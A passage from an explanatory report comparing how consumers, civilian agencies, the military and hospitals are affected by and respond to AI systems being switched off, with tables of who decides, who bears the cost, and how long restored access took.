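Nurses at Mass General Brigham rallied outside an AI forum in September to demand more investment in staff, two days before a vote on whether to authorise a strike (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). The same health system took part in the study that found modest time savings from scribes. A hospital's doctors may want to keep their AI tools while its nurses see the spending as money taken from patient care.

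Some nurses object to the supplier. On August 27 hundreds of them joined protests in eight cities to demand that hospitals immediately cut ties with Palantir, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026). The union condemned Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A hospital could meet the nurses' demand by buying similar software from another company, but that wouldn't help nurses who are worried about their jobs.

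None of these campaigns is known to have removed an AI system from a hospital, but they show that a hospital switch-off would have organised supporters, including people who could strike. Federal workers have been much quieter, and no government union is publicly known to have campaigned for the return of Claude after February.

### The four settings compared

| | Consumer chatbots | Civilian offices | The military | Hospitals |
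|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a switch-off | Supplier or government | President, agency heads or supplier | President or defence secretary | Hospital or supplier; regulators for medical devices |
| Who bears the cost | Individual users | Staff, and the public if AI runs a service | Analysts, commanders and troops | Clinicians, hospital finances and sometimes patients |
| How organised they are | Loosely, but they can cancel at once | Little open dissent | Users must obey orders | Strong associations and unions, on both sides |
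| Likely substitute | Another chatbot the same day | Usually another approved chatbot | Another model, after months of work | For scribes, typing or another product |
| What happened | OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then retired it | Several agencies replaced Claude within a week | The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months | England barred unapproved scribes, with unknown compliance |

Hospitals look the best protected, partly because nobody with authority over all of them is trying to take their AI away. Their associations can also lobby and sue without anyone's permission, whereas military users, who depend on AI for more dangerous work, can hardly campaign against the defence secretary.

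### Why institutions might be better protected

An official who shuts down an important service may have to answer for the consequences, while a company that retires a chatbot mainly has to answer to disappointed customers. If a screening programme loses its image-analysis software and patients wait months for results, they will want to know who decided to switch it off.

Institutions also have more reason to organise. Suppose one switch-off costs a million consumers $5 each, and another costs ten hospital systems $500,000 each. Both cost $5 million in total, but few consumers would spend an afternoon fighting over $5, while each hospital system could justify hiring a lawyer. Hospitals have even more reason to organise where AI helps them bill for more.

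Institutions can often ask for exemptions too. Civilian agencies can waive safeguards for high-impact AI, and the Pentagon's removal order allowed exceptions for essential missions. A consumer who needed GPT-4o for work had no comparable procedure.

The strongest evidence against this view is that the US government ordered its own military to remove Claude during a war, and the people who depended on it could not stop the removal. Consumers also recovered access sooner than institutions did:

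| What users lost | Time until it returned | Who restored it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for paying ChatGPT users | 5 days | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5, for selected organisations | 14 days | Commerce Department |
| Fable 5, for everyone | 19 days | Commerce Department |
| Claude, for many civilian agencies | About 5 weeks | A federal court |
| Claude, on the military's own systems | Had not returned by December 2026 | Nobody |

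OpenAI's quick reversal does not show that consumers are better protected in general. OpenAI was losing subscriptions and could fix the problem itself. A government loses no revenue when people are angry about an export-control order, and when such an order took Fable 5 away, consumers waited nearly three weeks to get it back. They might have little influence over a government that believed a chatbot was dangerous.

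### The Pentagon gave up a supplier and kept the capability

Someone who thinks institutions are better protected could reply that the Pentagon never gave up frontier AI. It replaced Claude with other companies' models and kept Claude running until they were ready. On this view, the military's dependence protected its access to AI, but not Anthropic's place as a supplier. The long phase-out supports this argument, since civilian agencies with easy substitutes switched within days. So does the NSA's continued use of Mythos, because the model was widely reported to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws.

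But consumers also had other AI to use. People who lost GPT-4o still had ChatGPT, and people who lost Fable 5 still had other versions of Claude. Comparing their experience with the Pentagon's is therefore little help in judging whether institutions or consumers would be better protected if they had to go without AI.

Two smaller cases are closer tests of whether institutions will give up an AI function. At the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, Veterans Affairs kept nearly all its deployed high-impact AI, and some other agencies relabelled systems as not high-impact. In Utah, AI prescribing continued after the medical board asked the state to suspend it. In both cases, officials who had approved the AI or were responsible for it made much of the decision. They could keep it in use without a public campaign or showing that stopping it would hurt anyone.

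A severe accident would make that kind of protection harder to sustain, because officials would also fear blame for leaving a dangerous system running. They might still hesitate if the harm from the AI was hard to see. Patients notice a clinic closure the same day, but a cancer that faulty software missed may not be found for a year.
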